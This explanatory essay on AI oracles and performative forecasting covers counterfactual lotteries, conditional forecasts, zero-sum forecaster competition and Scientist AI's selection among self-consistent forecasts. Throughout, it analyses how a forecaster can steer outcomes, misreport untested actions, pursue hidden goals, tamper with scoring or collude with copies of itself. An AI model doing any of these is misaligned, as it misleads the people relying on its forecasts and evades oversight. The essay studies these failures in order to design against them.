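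Hiding answers has a serious drawback, as Rubi and Johannes also note. If the station hides its forecast one evening in ten, it collects only about 36 scored forecasts a year. Even if the chance of a jam were always 80%, an estimate of that chance from 36 evenings would have a standard error of nearly seven percentage points. Hiding the forecast on half the evenings would reduce the error to about three points, but listeners would lose half their forecasts. The station can first train the oracle on old records, then use the hidden evenings both to correct it and to measure the forecast's influence.

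### When other forecasters keep publishing

The lottery can also fail if another organisation runs one of its own. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When OpenAI's draw hides its oracle's answer, DeepMind's is usually still visible to the market, and vice versa. Each oracle therefore learns to forecast a world that has reacted to the other's answer.

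Suppose two oracles forecast profits for the fictional company with an undisturbed profit of 6, and the market reacts to a single published forecast as it did in the experiment. The first oracle forecasts 6. The second sees that profits are 7.8 when its own forecast is hidden and the first oracle's is public, so it forecasts 7.8. The first then sees profits of 8.88 when its own forecast is hidden and the second's is public, so it moves to 8.88. The second moves to about 9.5, and the two converge on the self-consistent forecast of 10.5, even though neither has learned from a case in which anyone read its own forecast.

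If each organisation independently hides one answer in ten, both answers are occasionally hidden at once, and the forecasts settle at about 9.5 instead. With many oracles, hiding one answer would make almost no difference. The organisations could fix this by sharing a single draw, so that all their answers on a question were hidden together. The forecasts would then return to 6. But competitors would have to agree to this, and human forecasters who influence the market would have to join in too.

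This failure doesn't necessarily mean the oracles will again steer for a better score. When only one self-consistent forecast exists, they reach it through repeated correction, much as any retrained model would. The danger is greater when several forecasts would each come true if made, because the lottery no longer determines which one the oracles settle on.

### Other imagined worlds

An oracle could instead forecast a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle to get it. That oracle would face the same question, and the reasoning could continue until it reached a self-consistent forecast. A world in which nobody can build oracles avoids this problem, but it may be too different from ours for the forecast to be useful. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to forecast such a world either,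 since a random draw can't make oracles impossible, even temporarily.

They also suggest imagining a world where a simple oracle that always gives the same probabilities replaces the real one. For example, if the replacement announces a 50% chance of a jam, the real oracle should answer 65%, because 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. People in this imagined world have a forecast, so they have less reason to look for another, and the real oracle still can't influence the forecast they hear.

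In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer is immediately deleted. They warn that if this assumption is inconsistent with the training data, its probability is zero. Calculating a conditional probability means dividing by the probability of the assumption, so the result is zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies the training objective. A system with a hidden goal could then choose answers that steer events toward that goal. The lottery avoids this problem because some answers really do stay hidden.

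### Versions without a reward or without real hiding

The design doesn't depend on a reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) applies it to a system that reads a series of observations and predicts the next one. When the draw hides a prediction, the system receives a special signal, which becomes part of the series. The operators always ask for the best prediction assuming that the signal has just appeared.

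They can also ask for a prediction without that assumption and compare the two. For the fictional company, the answers would be 6 and 10.5, and Armstrong takes such a gap as a sign of how far the prediction could manipulate events. This check is easy to run, but it relies on how accurately the system models its readers. It can also miss influence when the two answers happen to agree. In the charity example, donors respond to the forecast, but the self-consistent forecast of 70% may equal the chance of success with no forecast.

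*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows how the design works using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. For an ordinary oracle scored on published forecasts, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward. In the paper's example, an oracle forecasts that a share will be worthless in a week, traders believe it, the company goes bankrupt, and the oracle gets the full reward.

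The diagram for a counterfactual oracle is a twin network, which contains two copies of the world. People read the answer and react in the actual world, while nobody reads it in the imagined one. The reward depends on the answer and on what happens in the imagined world, so no chain of arrows leads from the answer through its readers to the reward. This result depends on the diagram's assumptions, and a reworded question or a second oracle can add an arrow that completes such a chain.

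*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle whose forecasts are hidden only inside its planning model. The oracle learns how the real world works, then builds a model of it in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would score best in that model and displays it in the real world, so readers always get a forecast.

The drawback is that the real records may contain no blank screens. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the present one than a blank screen would. For the radio station, that could mean evenings when it broadcast only a forecast for a distant road. This is plausible for traffic, but it fails if the station has always broadcast a forecast for the main road. The oracle then has to work out what drivers would do without one, and as with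 the lender's records, it may not be able to do so from the data alone. Randomly hiding forecasts means that drivers sometimes go without them, but it lets the station check the answer.

### What the trained system might aim at

The derivation shows which answer earns the best score, but training may not produce a system that aims for that score. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) therefore criticises Armstrong and O'Rourke for calling their designs safe. An oracle might perform badly, perhaps dangerously, while adjusting to a change in the world. It might also predict that a hostile group will one day control its reward, and give answers that suit that group. Or it might imitate human judgment imperfectly and end up with values that no human has.

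In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the scoring software runs on a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so a capable oracle might tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not optimise for tampering, and that what mattered was the goal the system had acquired. Dai concluded that developers need a system that minimises its error while behaving as if it couldn't affect the result, even if it could. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and thought it might be hard to produce.

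They also disagreed about whether an oracle would sacrifice its current score to improve later ones. Dai argued that gradient descent should discourage this, because each update reduces the error on one question. Evan Hubinger thought that a system might still develop longer-term aims if those were easier to find in training. Krueger and colleagues' experiments give some reason for caution, because selecting among copies led systems to make their own future easier. The lottery is still worth using because it removes a reward for steering, even if a system could learn to steer in another way.

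### A short list of allowed answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer, with no lottery, but the oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the strictest version it may say only yes or no. More generally, the operators estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

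This limits persuasion much more than it limits steering. For example, a list of probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of ten still includes 80%, the forecast that gets the highest score in the charity appeal case.

Whether an oracle can steer the outcome with a short answer depends on the question. Suppose the operators ask which of 11 shares will do best next week, and the reward falls evenly from 1 for the best share to 0 for the worst. Without any announcement, share A would rise by 10% and share B by 8%. If naming a share adds one percentage point to its rise, B would still finish behind A, so only A is a correct answer. If naming it adds three points, B would rise by 11% and overtake A, so the oracle would earn the full reward for naming either. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions let the oracle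 make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

The design can handle some questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could support both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Judges can compare the projects subjectively, but they shouldn't know which one the oracle chose, because that might influence them.

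Splitting a long answer among several oracles can undermine a safety limit on message length. Choosing among 1,024 possible answers takes ten bits. If operators think that only messages of up to five bits are safe, they might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. The two halves could be harmless separately but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow this only if the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Each oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over a series of safe ones.

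### Forecasting a world the reader has left

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the forecast describes a situation they are not in. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. She wants to know what will happen after they have read it. Heitzig proposes that the oracle answer that question with a set of probabilities.

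The objection is correct, and it matters more when the forecast has more influence. When the station broadcasts 80%, the chance of a jam falls to 56%, so a driver who takes the forecast literally is badly misinformed. If very few drivers listened, so that the chance was 0.8 − 0.01p, it would fall only to 79.2%. The most influential forecasters also have the greatest opportunity to steer outcomes.

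But people often ask for a forecast because they hope to make it wrong. Holtman notes that we want an oracle's predictions about future risks to be self-defeating. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the biblical prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented and the city survived. If Jonah had allowed for their repentance in his forecast, he would have told them that the city was safe, and they might then have seen no reason to repent.

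A counterfactual oracle can also give a clear answer about the troubled bank, for which no public forecast can be correct because the regulator rescues the bank if the forecast chance of failure reaches 50%. If the regulator would not act without a forecast, the oracle answers 80%. The regulator then rescues the bank, and the chance of failure drops to 20%. The published figure is 60 points too high, but it gives the regulator a good reason to act.

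Even if nobody reads the forecast, however, people may still act. Suppose the regulator's staff would notice the trouble without the forecast and arrange a rescue. The oracle's hidden cases would include such rescues, so it would answer 20%. If the staff took this as a sign that the bank was sound, they might cancel the rescue. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, recommends wording predictions as what will happen "if no action is taken". That wording is clearer for a warning, but the lottery trains an oracle to predict what would happen without action only if people also refrain from acting in the hidden cases.

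A forecast obtained through the lottery can still do harm when it is published. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast, and depositors' fears raise this to 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p. The counterfactual oracle announces 20%, which raises the chance of failure to 30%. Announcing the self-consistent forecast of 40% would raise it to 40%, while publishing nothing would leave it at 20%. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal, a second copy of the system estimates whether revealing the answer would cause harm. This estimate doesn't change the answer, but it can give people grounds for withholding it.

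Successful warnings can also damage a forecaster's reputation. *Save 2050* warns that a platform will quickly lose trust if its predictions repeatedly seem to fail. If a station announces an 80% chance of a jam and the road jams on 56% of evenings, the station will look incompetent to anyone who checks. It should say in every broadcast that the figure assumes nobody has heard it, and publish the scores of its forecasts from the evenings when it withheld them.

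## Asking what would happen under each possible decision

A regulator deciding whether to rescue a bank needs to know how likely the bank is to fail with a rescue and without one. A counterfactual oracle gives only one probability, based on what the regulator would do if nobody read the forecast. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the outcome for each action someone might take. For the troubled bank, it would be 20% with a rescue and 80% without. No single published forecast could be right about this bank, but this pair of probabilities remains right whatever the regulator does after reading it.

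### When the action is the only path

In a simplified Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. As with the bank, no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly say that the chance is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Policymakers who want to avoid an outbreak will then impose distancing, and both forecasts will still be correct.

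Climate scientists publish forecasts of this kind when they project global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. Boeken and colleagues also mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland, where forecasters instead looked only a short time ahead so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the result.

Conditional forecasts work if the forecast can affect the event only by affecting the action. Under this separation condition, changing the forecast does not change the probability of the event once the action is fixed. Boeken and colleagues prove that the condition guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists. They also prove that no weaker condition guarantees this for someone who knows only what affects what, and not how. If the forecast can affect the event in any other way, there is always some possible response for which no conditional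 forecast is correct.

The condition fails for the bank if depositors also see the forecast. Suppose the chance of failure without a rescue is 0.6 + 0.25p, where p is the published figure for that case. The self-consistent figure is still 80%. But if the regulator does nothing, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing 95%, which frightens depositors and raises the chance of failure from 80% to about 84%. The forecaster can still gain by steering the outcome because the forecast affects depositors even when the regulator's decision is held fixed.

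One solution is to show the forecast only to the regulator. Another is to make a separate forecast for each combination of rescue decision and amount depositors withdraw. With two decisions and five levels of withdrawals, that makes ten forecasts. But the regulator can't choose how much depositors withdraw, so to use these forecasts it would also need a forecast of the withdrawals, and publishing that forecast could change them.

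The forecaster also has to predict the effect of an action, which can differ from what usually happens when people take it. If a regulator rescues only the banks that its inspectors consider weakest, rescued banks may fail more often than others even though rescues help. A forecaster who learned from records of these banks would wrongly warn against rescues. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. They acknowledge that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

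### A lie that nobody tests

Even when the separation condition holds, the user can only check the forecast for the action they take. This causes trouble even if the user is sensible and always takes the action that looks best, whereas the proof that no ordinary scoring rule works for every decision-maker relied on one who behaved perversely.

*Joint Scoring Rules* explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). The user wants outcome 1 and must choose between actions A and B. Outcome 1 has a 50% chance under A and a 25% chance under B, and the forecaster knows this. The user pays the forecaster according to the logarithmic score, written here as a penalty:

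| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Real chance of outcome 1 | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | 0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | 0.562 |

The forecaster does better by understating how well A would work, because B's result is easier to predict. This lie halves the user's chance of getting what they want. No one can detect the lie from the forecaster's record, because the user never tries A and the forecast for B is correct.

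In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the answer with the best expected score is exactly 70%, just too low for the patient to get the care. If it asks for conditional forecasts, the forecaster does best by correctly reporting a 90% risk without extra care and falsely reporting an even higher risk with it, so the unit withholds the care. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast, because the outcome is less uncertain when the risk of death is 90% than when it is 20%.

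Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single forecaster and a user who always takes the best-looking action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to specify which ones the user prefers. This is attractive for AI systems because it is very hard to specify how much people value every possible outcome. Each remedy below drops a condition of the theorem: that the user always takes the best-looking action, that the scoring rule is symmetric, or that there is only one forecaster.

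### Choosing at random

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studied the problem in markets where people bet on the results of different decisions. In its example, a project manager will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The market pays traders for improving its forecasts, but only for the developer the manager hires. If the trader is honest, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing. The trader can instead push the forecast for B below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the market pays the trader for correcting A's forecast.

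Their remedy is for the manager to give every action some chance of being chosen, then divide the score for the chosen action by the chance it had. Let d be the chance of choosing A and 1 − d the chance of choosing B. The expected penalty is

d × (A's penalty / d) + (1 − d) × (B's penalty / (1 − d)) = A's penalty + B's penalty.

The chances of each decision being chosen cancel out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.693 + 0.562 = 1.255. Reporting 20% for A raises this to 1.478.

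Randomising without dividing the scores may not be enough. If the user takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and doesn't adjust the scores, the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.680 if it is honest and 0.598 if it lies. The user tests the lie one time in ten, and the forecaster loses less from those tests than it gains from lying the rest of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that a user can't strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about an action the user will never take, any given report would earn both of them the same expected payment, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

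Giving every action some chance of being chosen can be expensive, because a user who gives an action a 1% chance must multiply its score by 100. Chen and colleagues show how to set the chances to fit a budget. If an unadjusted score could cost the user at most $100 and the user has $10,000, each action needs at least a 1% chance. The user can give the remaining probability to the action that looks best, but with more than 100 actions the budget is too small. In AI training, the difficulty is getting enough data, since an action with a one-in-a-million chance would come up about once in a million decisions.

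The user must also act on the random draw. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a manager who prefers the faster developer won't credibly promise to hire the slower one because of a random draw. Once a forecaster expects the manager to ignore the draw, it again has an incentive to lie. No one should accept even a one-in-a-million chance of having to take a catastrophic action to keep a forecaster honest.

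A user might instead score only the error, as Boeken and colleagues propose for ordinary performative forecasts. This removes the reward for steering towards B, but gives the forecaster no reason to be honest about an action that nobody takes.

### Paying for results

A user can also pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) compares this to giving a consultant shares in the client's firm. If the forecaster earns $1 whenever outcome 1 happens, it earns an average of 50 cents by leading the user to A and 25 cents by leading them to B.

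A fixed share rewards good advice but not accurate numbers, since a forecaster who said 90% for A would earn the same 50 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore offer shares at rising prices. The forecaster buys shares until the price reaches what they think a share is worth, which reveals how well they expect the action to turn out. One simple version gives a score of

vy − v²/2,

where v is the expected value that the forecaster reports for the best action and y is the value the user actually gets. Higher scores are better. If the true expected value is t, the average score is

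t²/2 − (v − t)²/2.

The second term penalises misreporting, much as the Brier score does. The first term increases with t, so the forecaster gains by leading the user to a better action rather than a more predictable one. If outcome 1 is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0, the expected score is 0.125 for an honest forecaster and only 0.031 for one that lies about A to make the user choose B.

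Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value. For example, an action that makes £50 for certain has the same expected value as one with equal chances of making £100 or nothing, so a forecaster who recommends the gamble has no incentive to reveal the risk. Any extra reward for describing the result accurately would give the forecaster a reason to recommend actions with predictable results.

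Boeken and colleagues show that a small accuracy bonus is safe if the user knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by at least some minimum amount. In the example they differ by 0.25, so an accuracy bonus that can never exceed 0.2 can't make it worthwhile to steer the user to B. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, which also covers actions that are almost equally good, for which only a bonus close to zero is safe.

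A user who wants a full forecast can also divide the work between two forecasters. One recommends an action and is rewarded for good results, and the other forecasts the outcome of that action and is rewarded for accuracy. As long as the user doesn't change their mind after reading the forecast, the second forecaster can't influence the choice, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works.

The main weakness of paying for results is that the user has to measure them. Hudson points out that outcomes may change what the user values or the user's ability to report it. For example, a forecaster paid according to patients' satisfaction ratings might recommend a treatment that makes patients feel better but shortens their lives. The danger is greater with a powerful AI system, because payment by results gives it a goal in the outside world.

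A forecaster may also have its own stake in the decision, such as a commission if the client chooses B. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes an extra payment that cancels the effect of the stake. If the commission is $1,000, the client could pay the forecaster $1,000 for choosing A, on top of the usual score. This method requires the client to know the size of the stake, although the paper also gives limits on how far the forecaster would misreport if the client knows the size only approximately. If the forecaster is an AI system that has developed an unintended goal, there may be nobody who can estimate its stake even roughly.

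### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution allows the user to take the best-looking action every time without specifying how much each outcome is worth. It requires at least two forecasters, each of whom forecasts the result of every action. Once the user has acted and seen the outcome, each forecaster's score is

rival's penalty − own penalty.

The two scores always add up to zero, so Hudson calls this zero-sum competition. With more than two forecasters, each one's penalty is compared with the average penalty of the others instead of a single rival's. If the forecasters disagree about an action, the user relies on the more favourable report.

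Hudson proves that this works if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can gain by being the only one to change their report. In any other equilibrium, the user still takes the action they would have chosen with full information, and every forecaster is honest about that action. Making the outcome more predictable lowers both forecasters' penalties equally, so neither gains from it.

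In Othman and Sandholm's example, these are the first forecaster's expected scores under the logarithmic rule:

| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Action taken | First forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% for A | Honest | A | −0.223 |
| Says 51% for B | Honest | B | −0.141 |
| Honest | Says 20% for A | A | +0.223 |
| Honest | Says 60% for B | B | +0.253 |

In the first row, the lie that worked for a single forecaster fails against an honest rival. The user relies on the rival's 50% forecast for A and takes A, so the first forecaster loses 0.223 for misreporting A. Exaggerating B changes the user's decision, but the forecaster then loses because its forecast for B is wrong.

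The last two rows show why the forecasters can't settle on the same dishonest forecast. If both said 20% for A, the user would choose B and both would score zero. Either could then gain 0.223 by giving an honest forecast for A, which would change the decision. If both said 60% for B, either could gain 0.253 by giving an honest forecast for B. The decision wouldn't change, because the user would still go by the other's 60%. Hudson's general proof uses the same two steps.

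The user's preference for the more favourable report prevents one forecaster from blocking a good action by disparaging it. In practice, a user might be reluctant to ignore the more pessimistic report. Hudson shows that with only two forecasters, a user who maximises expected value can average the reports instead. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to raise the average enough for the user to choose the best action. The longer version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging still works if groups of forecasters can coordinate, because all the others can jointly exploit one who lies. Averaging also works if the user occasionally leaves out a randomly chosen forecaster.

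Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these guarantees must be zero-sum in this way. Ordinary accuracy training is therefore unlikely to produce the same incentives by chance.

### Testing the competition

Hudson tested zero-sum competition in the same simulation in which training a model on its influence had made its forecasts less accurate overall. The simulation had eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the context, and a randomly generated neural network set the true probability of each outcome. The simulated user had random preferences and some chance of choosing each action.

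Hudson compared models trained alone with models trained in two kinds of competition. In the first, a model competed against a fixed copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the second, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other. In both kinds of competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen actions and about all eight possible actions, and the user's results kept improving. The models trained alone were the most accurate about the chosen actions, because they had influenced the user to choose predictable ones.

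Hudson then tested whether competition could remove steering that a model had already learned. Making the model compete against an identical copy worked about as well as removing its influence from training. This is to be expected, because two identical forecasts get equal penalties whatever the user does, so changing the decision can't improve either score. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed more of the steering, did so faster and gave the user better results. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the influence from training, but not over competition between identical copies.

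Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate forecast scores better if the user chooses the action on which the forecasts differ. A model whose forecast for an action was too pessimistic then has a reason to let the user try it. The main results also held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added forecasters or let the user choose only from the better half of the actions.

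The experiments show that developers can train small models this way and that the training can undo learned steering. They are a weaker test of the theorem's most useful conclusion, that the user can always take the best action, because the simulated user chose at random and so sometimes tried even unpopular actions. Hudson also built the models' influence directly into training, whereas a real model might learn to steer in other ways.

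### When one forecaster knows more

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a forecaster can again gain by steering the decision. In the example of the two developers, B has an 80% chance of finishing on time and A has a 70% chance. Both forecasters know B's chance, but only one knows A's, and the other thinks it is 50%. If both report their beliefs, the manager hires B and both score zero. If the better-informed forecaster says 81% for A, the manager hires A, who is less likely to finish on time. The exaggerated forecast has an expected penalty of 0.646 and the rival's forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.693, so the better-informed forecaster has an expected gain of 0.047.

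Lying benefits the forecaster only if the difference in knowledge between the two forecasters is large enough. If the rival thought A's chance was 60%, the same exaggeration would lose 0.013. So competition should work best between forecasters of similar ability. Hudson considers the problem less serious when both forecasts come from the same model, and the experiment with slightly different forecasts supports this. But randomly switching off parts of one model, as the experiment did, is a poor substitute for testing two systems with different information, such as models from competing companies.

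Another difficulty is that copies of one model might collude. Forecasters who care only about their scores gain nothing by colluding, because the scores always add up to zero, but they lose nothing either. If both wanted the user to choose B for some other reason, they could both forecast 20% for A and score zero, as they would by being honest. Either could gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement, which would tempt unrelated forecasters. But two copies with the same hidden goal might both keep to the agreement, perhaps without communicating, because each could expect the other to reason in the same way.

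Even without collusion, competition can fail to keep a forecaster honest if it has an outside goal. A forecaster that exaggerates B to 51% against an honest rival loses 0.141, so it would exaggerate if getting the user to choose B were worth more than 0.141 to it.

### Actions that nobody takes

Competition makes forecasters honest about the best action, but their forecasts for the other actions can be wrong, and the user may still need those. A hospital might want to know how much worse the second-best treatment is before deciding whether the best one is worth its cost. Developers might also want to train another AI system on forecasts for many actions, even though they can carry out only one. If those forecasts favoured predictable actions, the system trained on them would learn the same bias.

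Rival forecasters provide some protection against large lies. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the user takes A, so a forecaster could say less than the true 25% for B without being tested. But a rival could then say slightly more than 50% for B, which would make the user choose it. Under the logarithmic score, the rival would gain from this if the first forecaster had said less than about 8%, but not if the first forecaster had said 10%. Under the Brier score, the rival could never gain, even if the first forecaster had said 0%. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters more for untaken actions than for the best one.

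Hudson offers two ways to make forecasters honest about more actions. In the first, the user takes any action on which the forecasters disagree, or the best-looking action if they agree on everything. A forecaster then has to be honest about every action, and since honest forecasters who know the truth always agree, the user still takes the best one. In practice, even a tiny error in one report would create a disagreement, and the user would take that action whether or not it was a good one.

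The second way is to choose at random, but only among actions the user considers acceptable. Chen and colleagues showed that to reward honesty about every action, a user has to give each one some chance of being chosen. But Hudson proved that with competing forecasters, the user gets honest forecasts for any action that has some chance, and can rule out the rest. The hospital could occasionally use its second-best treatment without ever using a dangerous one. It can make that chance as small as it likes, and doesn't have to divide the forecasters' scores by the chance.

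This method again relies on the more favourable report for each action, and it needs some reasonable rules for the draw. For example, a better forecast for a treatment must not cause the hospital to rule it out. The guarantee also applies only to forecasters that maximise their scores perfectly. A model that learned by trial and error would still need many cases to learn not to misreport a treatment that the hospital almost never used.

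### Actions that are too broad

A conditional forecast can still influence the outcome if the listed actions leave some of the decision open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. A forecast that they won't enjoy a certain restaurant may lead them to order something cheap if they go there, which helps make the forecast come true. Listing individual dishes would leave less room for this but make the list much longer.

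The diner can divide the dishes into two groups and ask competing forecasters how lunch would turn out if the search continued within each group. The diner picks the group with the better forecast, divides it again and continues until one dish is left. Each step halves the list, so 1,024 dishes need ten comparisons instead of one for every pair. Hudson proves that the forecasters remain honest where it matters, even though early forecasts affect which questions the diner asks later.

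An even faster method is to ask one forecaster which dish the diner will choose. The competing forecasters then compare that dish with all the others as a group. In theory, one comparison is enough to find the best dish. But the first forecaster must be able to predict the result of the whole search, and, as in the slower method, the competitors must know the true probabilities.

A more detailed list helps only with decisions the diner makes. If other people see the forecasts and crowd into the recommended restaurant, the separation condition fails no matter how precisely the diner specifies the dish.

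## Choosing when several forecasts would each come true

Conditional forecasts work when the forecast can affect the event only through a decision. They don't help much with a bank run, because thousands of depositors read the same forecast and react to what they expect each other to do. Several forecasts may then be self-consistent. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a chance of p, the chance becomes

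f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets is zero, so f(p) = p and the forecast is correct. Other forecasts make themselves wrong:

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
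| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

### Why honesty cannot choose

Suppose the newspaper covers 100 banks like this one. If it announces a 10% chance of a run for each, about 10 will have runs. If it announces 90%, about 90 will. Both sets of forecasts are honest and perfectly calibrated. Studying the banks' accounts more closely wouldn't settle which set to publish, because f already reflects them.

Any way of choosing therefore affects depositors. Tossing a coin to choose between the 10% and 90% forecasts would lead to about 50 runs. Publishing nothing would leave depositors to guess for themselves, which might produce more runs than one forecast would and fewer than another.

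Scoring the forecaster for accuracy gives it a preference among self-consistent forecasts, but a poor one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the middle of three self-consistent forecasts scores worse than at least one of the outer two. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected score because it rewards certainty in either direction. If the forecaster may also misreport, it scores best by announcing 100%, which makes a run almost certain.

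The exponential rules that limit misreporting don't solve this, because the score they give an honest forecast rises with the probability of whichever outcome the designer calls "the event". If the event is a run, the forecast near 90% scores highest. If the designer instead asks whether the bank will avoid a run, the highest score goes to the forecast that makes a run about 10% likely. The wording of the question would therefore determine whether a run is likely at most of the banks.

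### Letting the starting point decide

One way to choose a forecast is to retrain the model repeatedly on the outcomes that follow its forecasts. If the model starts at 50%, runs occur at 47.6% of banks, and retraining lowers the forecast to match. Further rounds lower it to 44.6%, 41.0% and 36.7%, and it reaches 11.6% after ten rounds. If the model starts at 70%, the forecast rises to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and reaches 88.0% after ten rounds. In general, retraining ends at 10% from any starting forecast below 60% and at 90% from any above it.

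The slope of f explains why. It is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so each round of retraining shrinks a small deviation from those forecasts. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so each round enlarges the deviation. The 60% forecast is self-consistent, but a model would stay there only if it started at exactly 60% and never drifted.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this approach could be safer than maximising a score, because it doesn't select forecasts for their effects. They show that several other methods also lead to self-consistent forecasts or come close, including a prediction market in which each trader has little weight, and a model that adjusts its forecast to fit its beliefs while its beliefs adjust to the forecast. As with retraining, the result can depend on where the process starts.

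But the starting point may be accidental. Suppose one developer begins with records from calm years, when 5% of similar banks had runs, and another begins with records from a crisis, when 65% did. Their models will end up forecasting a 10% and a 90% chance of a run at the same bank. A model near 60% can end up at either forecast by chance. If each round of retraining uses 100 banks, the observed share of runs has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is enough to push the model across 60%.

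A developer who knows all this can choose the result by choosing the starting point. So can a developer who retrains from several starting points and keeps the model they like best. This method keeps the model from choosing, but it doesn't stop people from doing so without telling anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more cautious policy of using such forecasters only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and its consequences are acceptable.

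### Choosing in the open

In Scientist AI, training does not reward the predictor for the effects of its forecasts, and separate software chooses which forecast to give. For the bank, the software could query the predictor for the outcome of announcing each whole percentage from 0% to 100%, then list the announcements that would come true. Bengio and colleagues require the software to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

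They list several acceptable criteria, but most can't distinguish between the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. All three match their own results exactly, so they tie on accuracy. They also tie on the predictor's training score and its calibration on stored data, because a single predictor produced all three. A preference for the lowest predicted probability of harm does separate them. If the designers define harm as a bank run, the software publishes 10%.

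This is steering, since the software chooses the forecast for its effect on the event, but people have decided what the effect should be, and others can inspect and dispute their decision. That decision may be hard. If the bank is insolvent, a reassuring forecast could prevent a run this month while persuading depositors to leave their money in a bank that will fail next year. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the right harm is very difficult and don't try to solve that problem.

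Scientist AI's safety filter can also withhold the forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of harm too far. Suppose the chance of a run would be 5% without a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 10% would raise the odds from 1:19 to 1:9, so a filter that allows at most a doubling would withhold it. If the chance without a forecast were 30%, publishing 10% would lower the odds, and the filter would allow it.

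Sometimes no forecast would come true, as with the troubled bank that a regulator rescues once the forecast chance of failure reaches 50%. Bengio and colleagues say that the software can then publish a forecast whose error is roughly as small as possible. If it forecasts 50%, the regulator rescues the bank and the chance of failure is 20%, so the forecast is 30 points too high. If it forecasts 49%, there is no rescue and the chance of failure is 80%, so the forecast is 31 points too low. The software would therefore publish 50%, which has the smaller error.

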